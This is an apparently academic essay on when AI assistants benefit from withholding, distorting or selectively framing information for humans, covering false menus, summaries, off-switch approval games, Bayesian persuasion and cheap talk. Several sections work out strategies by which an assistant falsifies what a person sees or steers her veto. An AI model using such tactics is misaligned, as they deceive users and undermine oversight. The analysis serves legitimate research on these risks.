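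In other versions, each network saw only the cells next to it. Woodward and colleagues report that the assistants learned to seek information and to ask questions through their movements, and that the principals learned to answer. People who later took the principal's place scored significantly higher with a trained assistant than alone, without giving it a reward function or a full set of demonstrations. But the principal always knew the task, so the assistant was still seeking information about what she wanted, and the experiments never required it to tell her anything about the world.

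### The false menu

An assistant can also learn what a person wants without asking, by changing what she sees so that her next ordinary choice reveals it. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which this is the assistant's best action.

The human must run a job on one of two computers in a cluster. Each is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are made by either AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about AMD versus Intel, and the assistant knows neither preference. Later it must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. Getting the kind she prefers is worth 1 in her own choice and 10 in the assistant's later choice, and 0 is the payoff otherwise.

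Suppose both computers available today are CPU machines, one AMD and one Intel, and she is equally likely to have each preference. If the assistant shows her the true menu, she picks her favourite brand and gets 1. The assistant doesn't learn whether she prefers GPUs, so it must guess later, which is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If it makes one of the two machines look like a GPU machine, she chooses by her stronger preference, CPU or GPU. She gets a CPU machine of a random brand, worth 1/2 on average, but the assistant now knows what to pick later, which is worth 10, for a total of 10.5.

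If the later choice were worth r instead of 10, the false menu would earn 1/2 + r and the true one 1 + r/2. The false menu is better whenever r is more than 1, so the later choice only has to matter more than today's.

The false menu is observation interference at both the action level and the policy level. Unlike the filtered list of software versions, it gives the assistant information. The human goes without the true specifications and benefits only from the later choice.

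She may not even have to believe the menu. Suppose she knows that a menu with one GPU machine is sometimes false, and that the assistant then assigns the GPU label at random. If she prefers GPUs, she still does best to pick the labeled machine, because the label may be true and, if it isn't, both machines are equally good bets. Telling her the assistant's policy would therefore correct her beliefs without changing her choice.

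This doesn't contradict the theorem that an assistant without private information never needs to interfere, because there is another optimal plan in which the menu is always true. In that plan, when she sees two CPU machines, she picks the first if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, whatever their brands. This also earns 10.5. But she would have to give up her favourite brand to send a signal in a code the two had somehow agreed on, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible.

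To exclude such codes, they define a human who *acts naively*: whenever her choice doesn't affect what happens next in the world, she chooses the action with the highest immediate utility, even if the assistant could learn something from a different choice. They state in Proposition 5.2 that in some POAGs, every optimal policy pair has either a human who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes at both levels. In the same games, some optimal pair combines a naive human with an interfering assistant. This remains true even if the assistant can send her any message, because she has the information the assistant lacks.

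The assistant could simply ask her. If she could say "I prefer GPUs" and then choose from the true menu, the pair would earn 1 + 10 = 11. Asking would beat the false menu even if answering reduced that total, as long as the reduction was less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues reply that they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, and that asking before each one would be a nuisance. That is a fair point when each decision involves a different preference, but when the same preference governs many decisions, one question would settle them all and the argument for the false menu is weak.

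More generally, Theorem 5.3 shows that if both players have a free channel that can carry everything they privately know, some optimal pair of policies has a human who takes what she sees at face value and acts naively, and an assistant that doesn't interfere at either level. Even a naive human can send messages, because doing so doesn't lower her immediate reward. The assistant then no longer needs to test her with false menus to learn what she knows, or to hide data in order to tell her something. The earlier doubts about whether communication is free and reliable apply here too.

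### Larger games

Until recently, nobody had solved an assistance game with more than a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* uses a building game based on Minecraft in which the human wants a particular house and the assistant doesn't know which. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The pair gains a point whenever either player correctly places or removes a block and loses one for each mistake.

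The trained assistant uses one neural network to predict the human's actions and the rewards, and searches through possible futures to choose its own actions. With a simulated human, it raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80% and cut the blocks she had to place or break from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant learns from small corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself.

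Here the human again informs the assistant, but on a much larger scale. Her teaching is limited because the simulated human that the assistant trains with considers only the blocks and her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that her best plan also depends on what the assistant already believes, so a good teacher would adjust to those beliefs.

The game doesn't test whether an assistant would inform the human. She knows the goal and the assistant doesn't, and the assistant can only move and place or break blocks, not send her messages. A test would require the assistant to know something she needs to know, such as which parts of the ground will collapse under a wall, and to be able to either show it to her or conceal it.

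## When do the human's own limits make less information better?

The proof that free information never hurts assumes that a person with a better signal can ignore the extra detail and act as she would have without it. The theorems about assistants that never need to interfere assume the same. But some people can't ignore what they have seen, or they draw the wrong conclusion from it. An assistant that shares such a person's utility and has a correct model of her may do better by giving her less information.

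### Close calls

In Emmons and colleagues' example, a person running a terminal command has to choose between two flags, which are settings that change what the command does. Each flag is equally likely to be the better one. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better flag is worth 1 or 7 with equal chance. The assistant can show her the manual page, which lists both values exactly, or a short summary that only names the better flag. If she sees the summary, the flag it names is worth 4 to her on average.

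She is Boltzmann-rational, with a larger β meaning a more reliable human. If the two flags differ in expected utility by d, she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). At β = 1, this gives:

| What she sees | Difference d | Chance of picking the worse flag | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| manual, large difference | 7 | 0.1% | 0.006 |
| manual, small difference | 1 | 26.9% | 0.269 |
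| summary | 4 | 1.8% | 0.072 |

The first two rows are equally likely, so the manual loses 0.138 on average and yields 3.862, less than the summary's 3.928. She makes most of her mistakes on close calls, and the summary hides which calls are close.

The assistant here knows nothing that the manual wouldn't show her, and the theorem said that an assistant without private information never needs to interfere. But the theorem assumed that the human could turn the more informative signal into the less informative one herself. A rational reader of the manual could do this by noting the name of the better flag and forgetting the numbers, and she would get the full utility of 4. A Boltzmann-rational reader can't ignore the numbers, which affect how reliably she chooses.

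Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual page is easier to misread, but their formula doesn't describe misreading. In the model, the human understands the manual perfectly, knows that one flag is better by 1, and still picks the other more than a quarter of the time. This fits someone who takes less care when less is at stake. If her mistakes came from the length of the page, a manual that named the better flag in its first line might work as well as the summary.

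How the two pages compare depends on β:

| β | Manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.601 | 2.395 |
| 0.25 | 3.263 | 2.924 |
| 0.77 | 3.826 | 3.824 |
| 1 | 3.862 | 3.928 |
| 1.3 | 3.893 | 3.978 |
| 3 | 3.976 | 4.000 |

Jensen's inequality again explains why the order changes. A choice with difference d is worth d/(1 + e^(−βd)) to her. This curve bends upwards until d is about 2.4/β and downwards after that. She does better knowing whether d is 1 or 7 where the curve bends upwards, and knowing only the average where it bends downwards. At β = 0.25 the whole range from 1 to 7 lies on the upward part, so the manual is better for her. By β = 3 the whole range lies on the downward part, so knowing only the average is better. The two effects balance at a β of about 0.77.

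The less reliable human should get more detail because someone who chooses almost at random makes nearly as many mistakes on large differences as on small ones, and the manual helps her avoid some of the mistakes that lose 7. Emmons and colleagues prove that, for any decision, a signal never hurts when β is small enough. At β = 0 she picks at random, so the signal makes no difference. As β rises from 0, her expected utility grows at a rate equal to the variance of the options' utilities, and information never lowers that variance on average. For the flags, the variance is 6.25 with the manual and 4 with the summary.

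For large β, they have a result in the other direction, which holds only if the hidden detail never changes which option is best. Their Proposition E.2 prints the inequality the wrong way round: as worded, withholding the signal would never be better, which contradicts the text before it, the proof after it and the last rows of the table above. (The claim that the difference is strict also needs the signal to change the gaps between options. News that makes every option better by the same amount has no effect on her choice.)

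The condition on the best option matters. Suppose the flag that is better on average is worth 9 or −1 with equal chance, and the other is still worth 0. The average is still 4, so a summary that names the better flag still yields 3.928 at β = 1. The manual now yields 4.365, because she can usually avoid that flag when it is worth −1. As β grows, the manual's advantage approaches 0.5.

Since β multiplies the utilities, rescaling the rewards produces a similar example for every β (Proposition 6.3), so this motive can arise at any level of reliability short of perfection. In the flag example, however, the summary gains at most about 0.09, roughly 2% of the payoff, while at low β the manual gains up to 0.34. An assistant that misjudges how often she errs could therefore lose more by summarising than it could have gained.

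### A request she reads nothing into

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the assistant's request for approval and approves an action if it is good on average given what she sees. They consider this behavior realistic because experiments suggest that people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps about what other players will do.

Giving the *assistant* more information never lowers the payoff with such a human. Her rule is fixed, so the assistant can treat her as part of its environment, and the result for a single decision-maker applies. Giving *her* more information can lower it. Garber and colleagues prove this with six equally likely cases. She observes the row, the assistant observes the column, and blocking the action is worth 0:

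| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she sees the exact row, she approves in row 1 and refuses in rows 2 and 3 (the average in row 2 is −1/2). The assistant's best response is to ask every time, and the pair gets (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

If she can instead tell only whether she is in row 3, she approves in both rows 1 and 2, because their average payoff is (1 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = 1/4. The assistant asks in column A and switches itself off in column B, which keeps her from approving the case that loses 3. The pair averages (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. An assistant that could choose her signal would choose this coarser signal.

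A human who understood the request wouldn't need the coarser signal. If she knows that the assistant asks only in column A, she knows in row 2 that the action is worth 2, and approves it. The pair then gets 1/2 with the exact row, the same as with the coarse signal. If the assistant also named the column each time, she would approve everything in rows 1 and 2 except the case that loses 3, which raises the payoff to (1 + 2 + 1)/6 = 2/3. With the coarse signal, naming the column would leave the payoff at 1/2. The coarse signal makes up for the inference she doesn't make, but it also removes information she would need if she learned to make it.

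### Altering what she sees to correct what she believes

An assistant can also leave the amount of information alone and change its form. *Assisted Perception* (2020) describes a method for people who misinterpret what they see in a predictable way. The assistant sees the true observation o and forms its own belief b about the state s. It also has a model of the user, b̂, which predicts what she would believe after any observation it might show her. It then shows her the observation õ that minimises

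D(b(s | o) ‖ b̂(s | õ)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far her predicted belief is from the assistant's. This measure becomes very large if she would almost rule out a state that the assistant considers likely. After each run of the task, the assistant refits its model of her to the observations it showed and the actions she took.

Suppose a driver who steers by a screen overestimates every distance by 50%. An accurate picture of an obstacle 20 metres away leads her to believe that it is 30 metres away. If the assistant divides every distance by 1.5, it draws the obstacle at about 13 metres, and this inaccurate picture gives her the correct belief. Someone who knew the rule could multiply by 1.5 to recover the original distance, so the two pictures are equally informative and the change isn't observation interference.

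The same approach could help the gambler in Whitmeyer's example, who overreacts to good news and accepts a bet she should decline. An assistant could give her a weaker version of the news, so that she ends up believing the correct odds.

This method needs an up-to-date model of the user. If the driver learns to judge distances correctly and the assistant hasn't noticed, she will believe that the obstacle is 13 metres away. The method also corrects the user's mistakes of inference but not her mistakes of choice, because it aims only to make her beliefs accurate. In the flag example, the manual gives her exactly the assistant's own belief, so an assistant using this method would show her the manual and accept 3.862 instead of 3.928.

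### Limited attention

In 1971, the economist Herbert Simon called for "intelligent information-filtering systems" to help people who have more to read than they can manage. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) ask when a well-meaning adviser should filter and when he should pass on everything. In their model, the adviser offers a signal, and the reader can skim it by adding any noise she likes. She weighs making a better decision against the effort of reading. The adviser wants her to decide well and gives no weight to her effort.

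They prove that passing on everything is best in all such problems if and only if there are exactly two possible states. With two states, the reader can only use information to tell them apart, so she can't spend her attention on the wrong thing. In the installation case, where CUDA either works or doesn't, this adviser would show the whole log. With three or more states, she also chooses *which* distinctions to learn, and the adviser may want to steer that choice by withholding some of them.

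The same economists' *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) solves a case with three states. A teacher prepares a student for an exam on which the right answer θ to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may answer with any number a between −1 and 1 and loses (a − θ)² points, so his best answer is the average value of θ under his beliefs. The effort of learning lowers his payoff by κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after, where a larger κ means that attention takes more effort.

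If the three answers are equally common, their model gives the following average losses, first when the teacher provides everything and then under the teacher's best plan:

| κ | Teacher's best plan | Points lost (everything → best plan) | Points lost plus effort (everything → best plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | provide everything | 0 → 0 | 0.267 → 0.267 |
| 0.7 | mark some true or false questions as uncertain | 0.222 → 0.090 | 0.378 → 0.451 |
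| 1 | present every uncertain question as true | 0.222 → 0.167 | 0.444 → 0.500 |

When κ is between 0.5 and 2 and the teacher provides everything, the student learns only which way each answer leans, so he answers 2/3 or −2/3. He doesn't learn to recognise the uncertain questions, because doing so would change his answers too little to be worth the effort. At κ = 0.7, the teacher marks about one in seven of the true or false questions as uncertain. This makes the "uncertain" label less precise and therefore easier to learn, just enough that the student is willing to learn all three labels. At κ = 1, the teacher would have to mislabel too many questions to achieve this, so she drops the "uncertain" label. The student then answers −1 to the false questions and 1/2 to all the others. Above κ = 2, he ignores whatever the teacher provides.

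The last column shows that, counting his own effort, the student is worse off under the teacher's plan whenever it withholds something. This is true in general, because a reader who is given everything can produce any noisier version for himself, and having more options can't hurt someone who chooses well. An assistant that shared his whole utility, including the effort, would therefore give him everything. Lipnowski and colleagues' adviser gains from withholding only because he doesn't count the reader's effort.

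Withholding information makes sense when someone else bears the consequences of a bad decision. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a 2012 study of courts by Lester, Persico and Visschers. In it, a judge decides what evidence a jury may consider, and the jurors then choose which pieces to examine. In some of the study's examples, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors. A defendant has good reason to prefer fewer errors, even if the jurors would rather decide for themselves whether to examine the excluded evidence.

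The model also assumes that the effort of reading depends only on what the reader ends up learning, so skipping material takes none. But someone who faces a thousand search results has to spend time finding out which ones to skip. An assistant that shares her utility has a reason to summarise them to spare her that work, even when it gives her effort as much weight as she does.

### When knowing is unpleasant in itself

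In all these cases, the human cares about her beliefs only because they guide her choices. But beliefs also make people worry, hope and look forward to things, as with Schwarz's novel reader. The reward in a POAG has no term for how a belief feels, so the theorems about interference don't apply to an assistant that takes such feelings into account.

The earlier argument about curvature does still apply. Let q be the probability she gives to some bad outcome, v(q) the expected utility of her best decision at that belief, and h(q) the utility of holding the belief. An assistant that shares both wants to maximise the average of

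V(q) = v(q) + h(q).

If V is convex, the assistant does best to tell her everything, and if V is concave, it does best to say nothing. Both results follow from Jensen's inequality. Since v is always convex, silence can be best at every starting belief only if h is concave enough to outweigh v's convexity. The condition for a single starting belief μ is weaker. Silence is best there if some straight line meets the graph of V at μ and lies on or above the graph everywhere else.

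Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of an incurable illness, and the assistant has seen the test result. Let q be the probability she assigns to being ill. If worry lowers her utility by 8q², a small chance bothers her much less than near-certainty. She loses 0.08 if the assistant says nothing and an average of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 if it tells her the result, so she is better off not knowing. If worry instead lowers her utility by 8√q, even a small chance is dreadful. She then loses about 2.5 if the assistant says nothing and an average of 0.8 if it tells her, so she is better off knowing. Certainty of illness lowers her utility by 8 in both cases, so whether the assistant should tell her depends on how her worry grows as q rises from 0 to 1.

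Now suppose the illness is treatable and worry lowers her utility by 8q², where q is the chance she assigns to being ill. Untreated illness lowers her utility by 10, and a treatment that always works lowers it by 2. If the assistant says nothing, she puts her chance of illness at 10%, declines the treatment and gets −1 − 0.08 = −1.08 on average. If it tells her the result, she gets 0.1 × (−2 − 8) = −1. The best plan is to recommend the treatment to every patient who is ill and to one in nine of those who are healthy, and to tell the rest that they are well. A patient who receives the recommendation puts her chance of illness at 50% and takes the treatment, and her worry lowers her utility by 8 × 0.25 = 2. The average over all patients is 0.2 × (−2 − 2) = −0.8. Compared with telling every patient her result, the unnecessary treatments lower the average by 0.2 and the milder worry raises it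 by 0.4.

Such a plan is hard to stick to. When the assistant sees that a patient is healthy, it can spare her a loss of 4 by telling her so. If it always does this, patients can infer from a recommendation that they are certainly ill, and the average falls back to −1. Silence has the same problem, because if the assistant shares good news whenever it has some, patients can infer bad news from silence. The assistant can gain from withholding here only if it commits to a policy before it sees the result and the patient knows the policy.

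### Leaving the full data one click away

Many people would object to an assistant that treats healthy patients to spare others worry, even if the patients' average utility rises. The objection applies to the other cases too. If a person's fallibility is a reason to withhold information, an assistant can use it to justify withholding almost anything, and she can't easily dispute a decision she doesn't know about. A common reply is that the assistant can show a summary and leave the full data one click away. This may or may not keep the benefit of withholding it, depending on whether she would click and what happens if she does.

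In the flag example, suppose the summary links to the manual, so she can open it. At β = 1 the summary is worth 3.928 and the manual 3.862. Because these values are so close, the Boltzmann formula predicts that she opens the manual about 48% of the time, which gives an average of 3.896. The link therefore halves the summary's small gain over the manual. It may also change how Emmons and colleagues' definition classifies the summary. An action interferes only if the alternative would have been more informative *whatever the human did*. If she can open the manual in the same step, she can get the same information either way, so the summary no longer counts as interference.

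The patient wouldn't click to see her result. After a recommendation, she would be equally likely to learn that she is well, which is worth 0 to her, or that she is ill, which is worth −10. The average of −5 is worse than the −4 she gets by taking the treatment without finding out. The assistant therefore loses nothing by offering her the result.

The student would click the link, because he prefers to have everything. The teacher's plan works only if he can't get the rest, so the link would undo its whole benefit. Removing the link would be ordinary paternalism, because a teacher who doesn't share the student's utility would be overriding his judgement about how much effort the exam is worth.

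The reply is hardest to defend when the human infers nothing from the assistant's request. Suppose she knows that she isn't in row 3 and can click a link to see whether she is in row 1 or row 2. She thinks approving blindly is worth 1/4 and looking first is worth 1/2, so she looks. But the assistant asks only in column A, so when it asks, approving blindly is actually worth (1 + 2)/2 = 3/2. The link lowers her payoff even though the assistant shares her utility. However, she clicks because she doesn't know when the assistant asks, and this could be explained to her in one sentence. If she understands the explanation, she does at least as well with the exact row as without it. The case for hiding the row from her is therefore strongest when she doesn't take in explanations, and an assistant would need evidence of that about her in particular.

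The link also lets her open the manual now and then to check whether the summaries name the right flag. None of these payoffs include that benefit, because all the examples assume that the assistant models her correctly and shares her goals.

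## How far must the assistant's utility differ from the human's before it gains from her ignorance?

Suppose the assistant in the installation case earns a bonus k whenever the researcher launches her experiment, perhaps because its maker sells computing time. A launch is still worth 10 to her if the installation works and −20 if it is broken, but the assistant gets 10 + k or −20 + k. She knows about the bonus and reasons perfectly. How large must k be before the assistant would rather she didn't read the log?

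The assistant's extra utility from a launch, k, must be more than 20. The human thinks the installation has a 0.7 chance of working, so without the log she launches, which is worth 1 + k to the assistant. If she reads the log, she launches with probability 0.7, which is worth 0.7(10 + k) = 7 + 0.7k. The assistant therefore gains from her ignorance only if 0.3k is more than 6. At k = 19, a successful launch is worth almost three times as much to the assistant as to her, but the assistant's expected utility is still higher if she reads the log.

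In other games, even a tiny difference in utility gives the assistant a reason to conceal something. Whether it gains from her ignorance depends less on the size of the difference than on the situations in which the two disagree about what she should do.

### The assistant's payoff at each of her beliefs

Let μ be her belief about the state of the world, and let a*(μ) be the action she considers best at that belief. The assistant's expected payoff is then

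V(μ) = E_μ[Uᴬ(s, a*(μ))].

She chooses the action using her own utility, and the assistant evaluates the result using its own. If the utilities are the same, V is the convex function v from the launch decision, so no signal can lower V's average. If they differ, V can drop, jump or bend downwards.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out what an informed party can achieve by choosing the signal. A signal splits the human's starting belief into several possible beliefs that average to it, as the log did. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any split with this average can be produced by some signal. A string stretched tightly over the graph of V traces the *concave envelope* of V, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below V. The envelope's height at her starting belief is the most the assistant can expect to get from any signal.

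Some signal is better for the assistant than silence wherever the string lies above V. That signal may be full disclosure, as it is when V is convex. The assistant gains from withholding something only if the string also lies above the average utility the assistant would get by revealing the state.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example has a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Three defendants in ten are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. V is therefore 0 when her belief in guilt is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If the prosecutor's investigation reveals nothing, she acquits everyone, and if it reveals everything, she convicts 30%. The best investigation for him reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A "guilty" report then raises her belief in guilt to exactly 1/2, so she convicts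 60% of defendants, even though she knows how he designed the investigation. Her verdicts are correct 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

Bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can make the better-informed one less forthcoming. If the judge were willing to convict at a 0.4 probability of guilt, her preferences would be closer to the prosecutor's. But because she would need less convincing, he could report "guilty" for nine of every fourteen innocent defendants and win 75% of cases.

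### Agreeing on the best action

In the installation case, a bonus of 20 is also the point at which the assistant starts to prefer a launch on a broken machine. Below 20, the assistant and the human value a launch differently but agree on when to launch. Full information is the best signal for the assistant whenever it agrees with the human about the best action in every state.

The proof is short. Write a*(s) for what she does when she knows that the state is s. Whatever signal σ the assistant sends and whatever she then does, its payoff in state s can't exceed the payoff from the action it likes best there. Averaged over states,

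E[Uᴬ(s, a(σ))] ≤ E[maxₐ Uᴬ(s, a)] = E[Uᴬ(s, a*(s))].

The equality holds because the two agree on the best action, and the right side is what the assistant gets if she knows everything. (If she considers two actions equally good, she has to pick the one that the assistant prefers.)

This result doesn't cover partial information. When k = 10, the two agents agree on what to do in both states, and the assistant gets 11 if she launches without reading the log and 14 if she reads it. Now suppose there is no log, only a rough test that moves her belief to 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chance. At 0.8 she launches, which is worth 14 to the assistant, and at 0.6 she holds back. The test raises her average from 1 to 2, but the assistant would rather she didn't see it, because its own average falls from 11 to 7. At a belief of 0.6, a launch is worth 8 to the assistant and −2 to her, so they disagree about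 launching even though they would agree if they knew the state.

An assistant that shares her utility can't go wrong by passing on whatever information it has. If it agrees with her only about the best action in each state, the same holds only when it can tell her the whole truth. If the best evidence available is a rough test, the two must agree about what to do at each belief the test might produce. This condition is stricter, and many assistants that meet the looser one would fail it. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest defining the "state" as the result of the most informative signal the sender could generate, and the proof applies to this case under that definition.

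### A bonus for every approval

Agreement in every state is much harder to achieve when actions can be slightly good or slightly bad. In one off-switch game, the assistant knows the utility u of an action, and the human, who knows only that u is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, decides whether to approve it. If she approves, she gets u and the assistant gets u + b; if she blocks it, both get 0. Because u averages 0, she is indifferent between approving and blocking without further information, and we assume that she approves.

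If she learns u, she approves when it is positive, and the assistant gets

½∫₀¹ (u + b) du = 1/4 + b/2.

If she learns nothing, the assistant gets b. Telling her nothing therefore benefits the assistant only if b is more than 1/2, which is a large bias given that the best available action is worth 1.

The assistant can do better if it may choose what to tell her. It wants every action with u above −b to go ahead, so it tells her to approve those and block the rest. For any b below 1, the actions it recommends are worth (1 − b)/2 to her on average, which is positive, so she follows the advice. The assistant gets

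½∫₋ᵦ¹ (u + b) du = (1 + b)²/4 = 1/4 + b/2 + b²/4,

which is b²/4 more than if she knew u. She gets (1 − b²)/4, which is b²/4 less. No signal can be better for the assistant, because it gets exactly what it would if it made every decision itself. She keeps her veto and uses it, but only when the assistant wants her to.

The assistant can achieve that while being less vague. It could report u exactly whenever u is more than b away from zero, and otherwise say only "close to zero". She would put the average of those close cases at 0 and approve them by default. If that message covered only values between −b and 0, she would know the action was bad, so the assistant has to mix these actions with enough good ones to bring the average up to zero, though a few very good actions can offset many slightly bad ones.

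So for any b above 0, however small, the assistant gains by concealing something. But the effect grows with the square of b:

| b | Assistant, if she learns u | Assistant, if she knows nothing and approves | Assistant, with its best signal | Human, with that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.3025 | 0.2475 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.8 | 0.650 | 0.800 | 0.8100 | 0.0900 |

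At b = 0.1 she loses 1% of the 0.25 that full information would give her, and at b = 0.5 she loses 25% of it.

Suppose instead that she refuses when she knows nothing. Silence now gives the assistant 0, so for every positive b it would rather have her fully informed than fully ignorant. Only an assistant that dislikes acting, with b below −1/2, would gain from saying nothing. The assistant can still be selective about what it tells her, though. Its best signal and her loss of b²/4 don't change, because the actions it recommends approving are still good for her on average.

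She does worse if approving blindly would lose on average. Suppose u lies between −1 and 1/2, so that the average loss is 1/4. An assistant with b of at least 1/2 can get her to approve every action with u above −1/2. The approved actions then average 0, so she gains nothing from the advice, just as the judge gains nothing.

Both utilities in this example are linear in u, so only the average m of her belief matters. The assistant's payoff is 0 when m is below zero and m + b otherwise. A string stretched over the graph of this payoff against m has a height of (1 + b)/2 at m = 0, or 0.55 when b = 0.1, but the best signal earns only 0.3025. To reach 0.55, the assistant would have to convince her that u was exactly −1 or exactly 1, and u is rarely near either. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that a graph of averages gives only an upper limit on what a signal can earn. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach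 to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) later characterised which averages a signal can produce. Economists understand far less about which signal is best when utilities aren't linear in the state, according to *Persuasion and Matching*.

### An assistant that can't locate her threshold

The conclusion that any bias leads to some concealment assumes the assistant knows that the human approves exactly when u looks positive. But in an assistance game, she knows things about her own preferences that the assistant doesn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a receiver's private information smooths the graph of V, and in this example the smoothing creates a range of b that leads to no concealment.

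Let approval carry a personal drawback r for her, such as how much she minds having her files touched. Only she knows r, and the assistant thinks it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation d. An approved action is worth u − r to her and u − r + b to the assistant. If she believes that u averages m, she approves whenever r is no more than m, and the assistant expects

V(m) = E[max(m − r, 0)] + b · Pr(r ≤ m).

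The first term is the payoff the two share, and it is convex as before. The second is the bonus multiplied by the chance that she approves. With g for the height of the bell curve, the first term has curvature g(m), and the second has curvature bg′(m) = −bmg(m)/d². Together,

V″(m) = g(m)(1 − bm/d²).

Since m never exceeds 1, V is convex everywhere if b ≤ d², so the assistant does best to tell her exactly what u is. With d = 0.5, it has no reason to hide anything unless b exceeds 0.25.

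Once b exceeds d², the assistant starts to blur the differences between the best actions, those with u above d²/b. The human would probably approve these anyway, so the chance of approval rises less when her estimate of one goes up than it falls when her estimate of another goes down by the same amount. As d shrinks towards zero, the safe range disappears and the assistant conceals at any b. The limit is d² because r follows a bell curve, and a different distribution would give a different limit. If r were equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance of approval would be a straight line, and no bias of this kind would give the assistant a reason to conceal.

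### Choosing an amount

It also matters that the decision was yes-or-no. Suppose instead that the researcher has to book computing time for a job that needs u hours, where u lies between 0 and 1. If she books a hours, she loses (a − u)². The assistant loses (a − u − b)², so it wants her to book b hours more than the job needs, and the two now disagree about the best action in every state.

She books her average estimate of u. The error in that estimate averages zero, so the assistant's expected loss at belief μ is

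Var_μ(u) + b²,

where Var_μ(u) is how uncertain she is about u. The assistant loses b² whatever she knows and can only reduce the other term, by telling her more. Before it learns u, it would therefore choose to reveal everything, however large b is. Agreement on the best action is enough to make full information optimal, but it isn't necessary.

Kamenica and Gentzkow have a similar example with a lobbyist and a politician. The politician wants the policy ω that is best for society, and the lobbyist wants αω + (1 − α)ω*, a compromise between that policy and a fixed target ω*. The lobbyist does best to commission a study that reveals ω fully if α is above 1/2, and no study if it is below. His choice depends on whether his preferred policy moves with the facts more than half as much as hers does, not on how extreme his target is. So an assistant can gain from informing its user even if it always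 wants a little more of something than she does, but not if it wants the same thing whatever the facts are.

### When she has to take its word

So far the assistant has been able to promise a way of reporting and stick to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this realistic where the law requires disclosure, where researchers register a trial before they run it, or where the receiver watches the test herself. Most conversation has no such safeguard, so an assistant that has learned u and can type whatever it likes may gain by breaking its promise.

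Whether the assistant can commit makes no difference to its best signal in the yes-or-no game, because the assistant recommends approval exactly when it wants approval. A promise to report u exactly wouldn't be credible, since the assistant would claim a positive u whenever the true value lay between −b and 0. The prosecutor does need commitment, because if he were free to say "guilty", he would say it every time and the judge would ignore him.

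Crawford and Sobel studied such unverifiable messages, which economists call cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that the informed party in effect divides the possible values of u into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it.)

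We can find the intervals for the computing-time example, with u equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When the researcher hears which interval u is in, she books the midpoint. Let x be a cut between an interval of length ℓ and the next one, of length ℓ′. If u is exactly x, the assistant must be indifferent between the two messages, otherwise it would misreport values just beside the cut. Its favourite booking there is x + b, which must lie halfway between the midpoints x − ℓ/2 and x + ℓ′/2. This gives

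ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. The assistant wants bookings to be high, so its messages about high values are the least believable and must be the vaguest.

The lengths of the N intervals add up to 1, so Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, where ℓ₁ is the length of the first. Two intervals fit only if 4b is less than 1, so the assistant can't convey anything once b reaches 1/4. At b = 1/20, at most three intervals fit. Their lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, so the cuts are at 2/15 and 7/15.

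At b = 1/20, the researcher's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if the assistant said nothing and 0 if she knew u. The assistant's average loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if she knew u. She remains partly ignorant because she can't trust what the assistant says. If it could bind itself to tell the truth, each of them would lose about 0.016 less.

She would do better to believe every word. The assistant would then overstate each job by 1/20, and she would lose at most 0.0025, which is less than she loses by knowing about the bias.

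Crawford and Sobel show, under further assumptions, that before the informed party learns u, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the listener does better in this equilibrium as their preferences get closer. This is more reassuring than the prosecutor's case, where closer preferences meant less information. But an equilibrium with no information also always exists, even at b = 0. If she ignores everything the assistant types, the assistant has no reason to type anything true.

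### When the assistant can show proof

A log file is better evidence than the assistant's word, provided the assistant can't forge it. *Persuasion games*, in which the informed party can withhold facts but can't misstate them, therefore have very different outcomes. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who knows the quality of his product and wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with making essentially the same argument a year earlier.

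Suppose the assistant earns a commission on every hour the researcher books, and has a benchmark result that proves how many hours the job needs. If she assumed an average job of 1/2 whenever the assistant stayed silent, it would show her the benchmark for any job above 1/2. Silence would then mean a job below 1/2, or 1/4 on average, so the assistant would also show her the benchmark for any job above 1/4. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until the assistant stays silent only about the smallest possible job, so the researcher always learns u.

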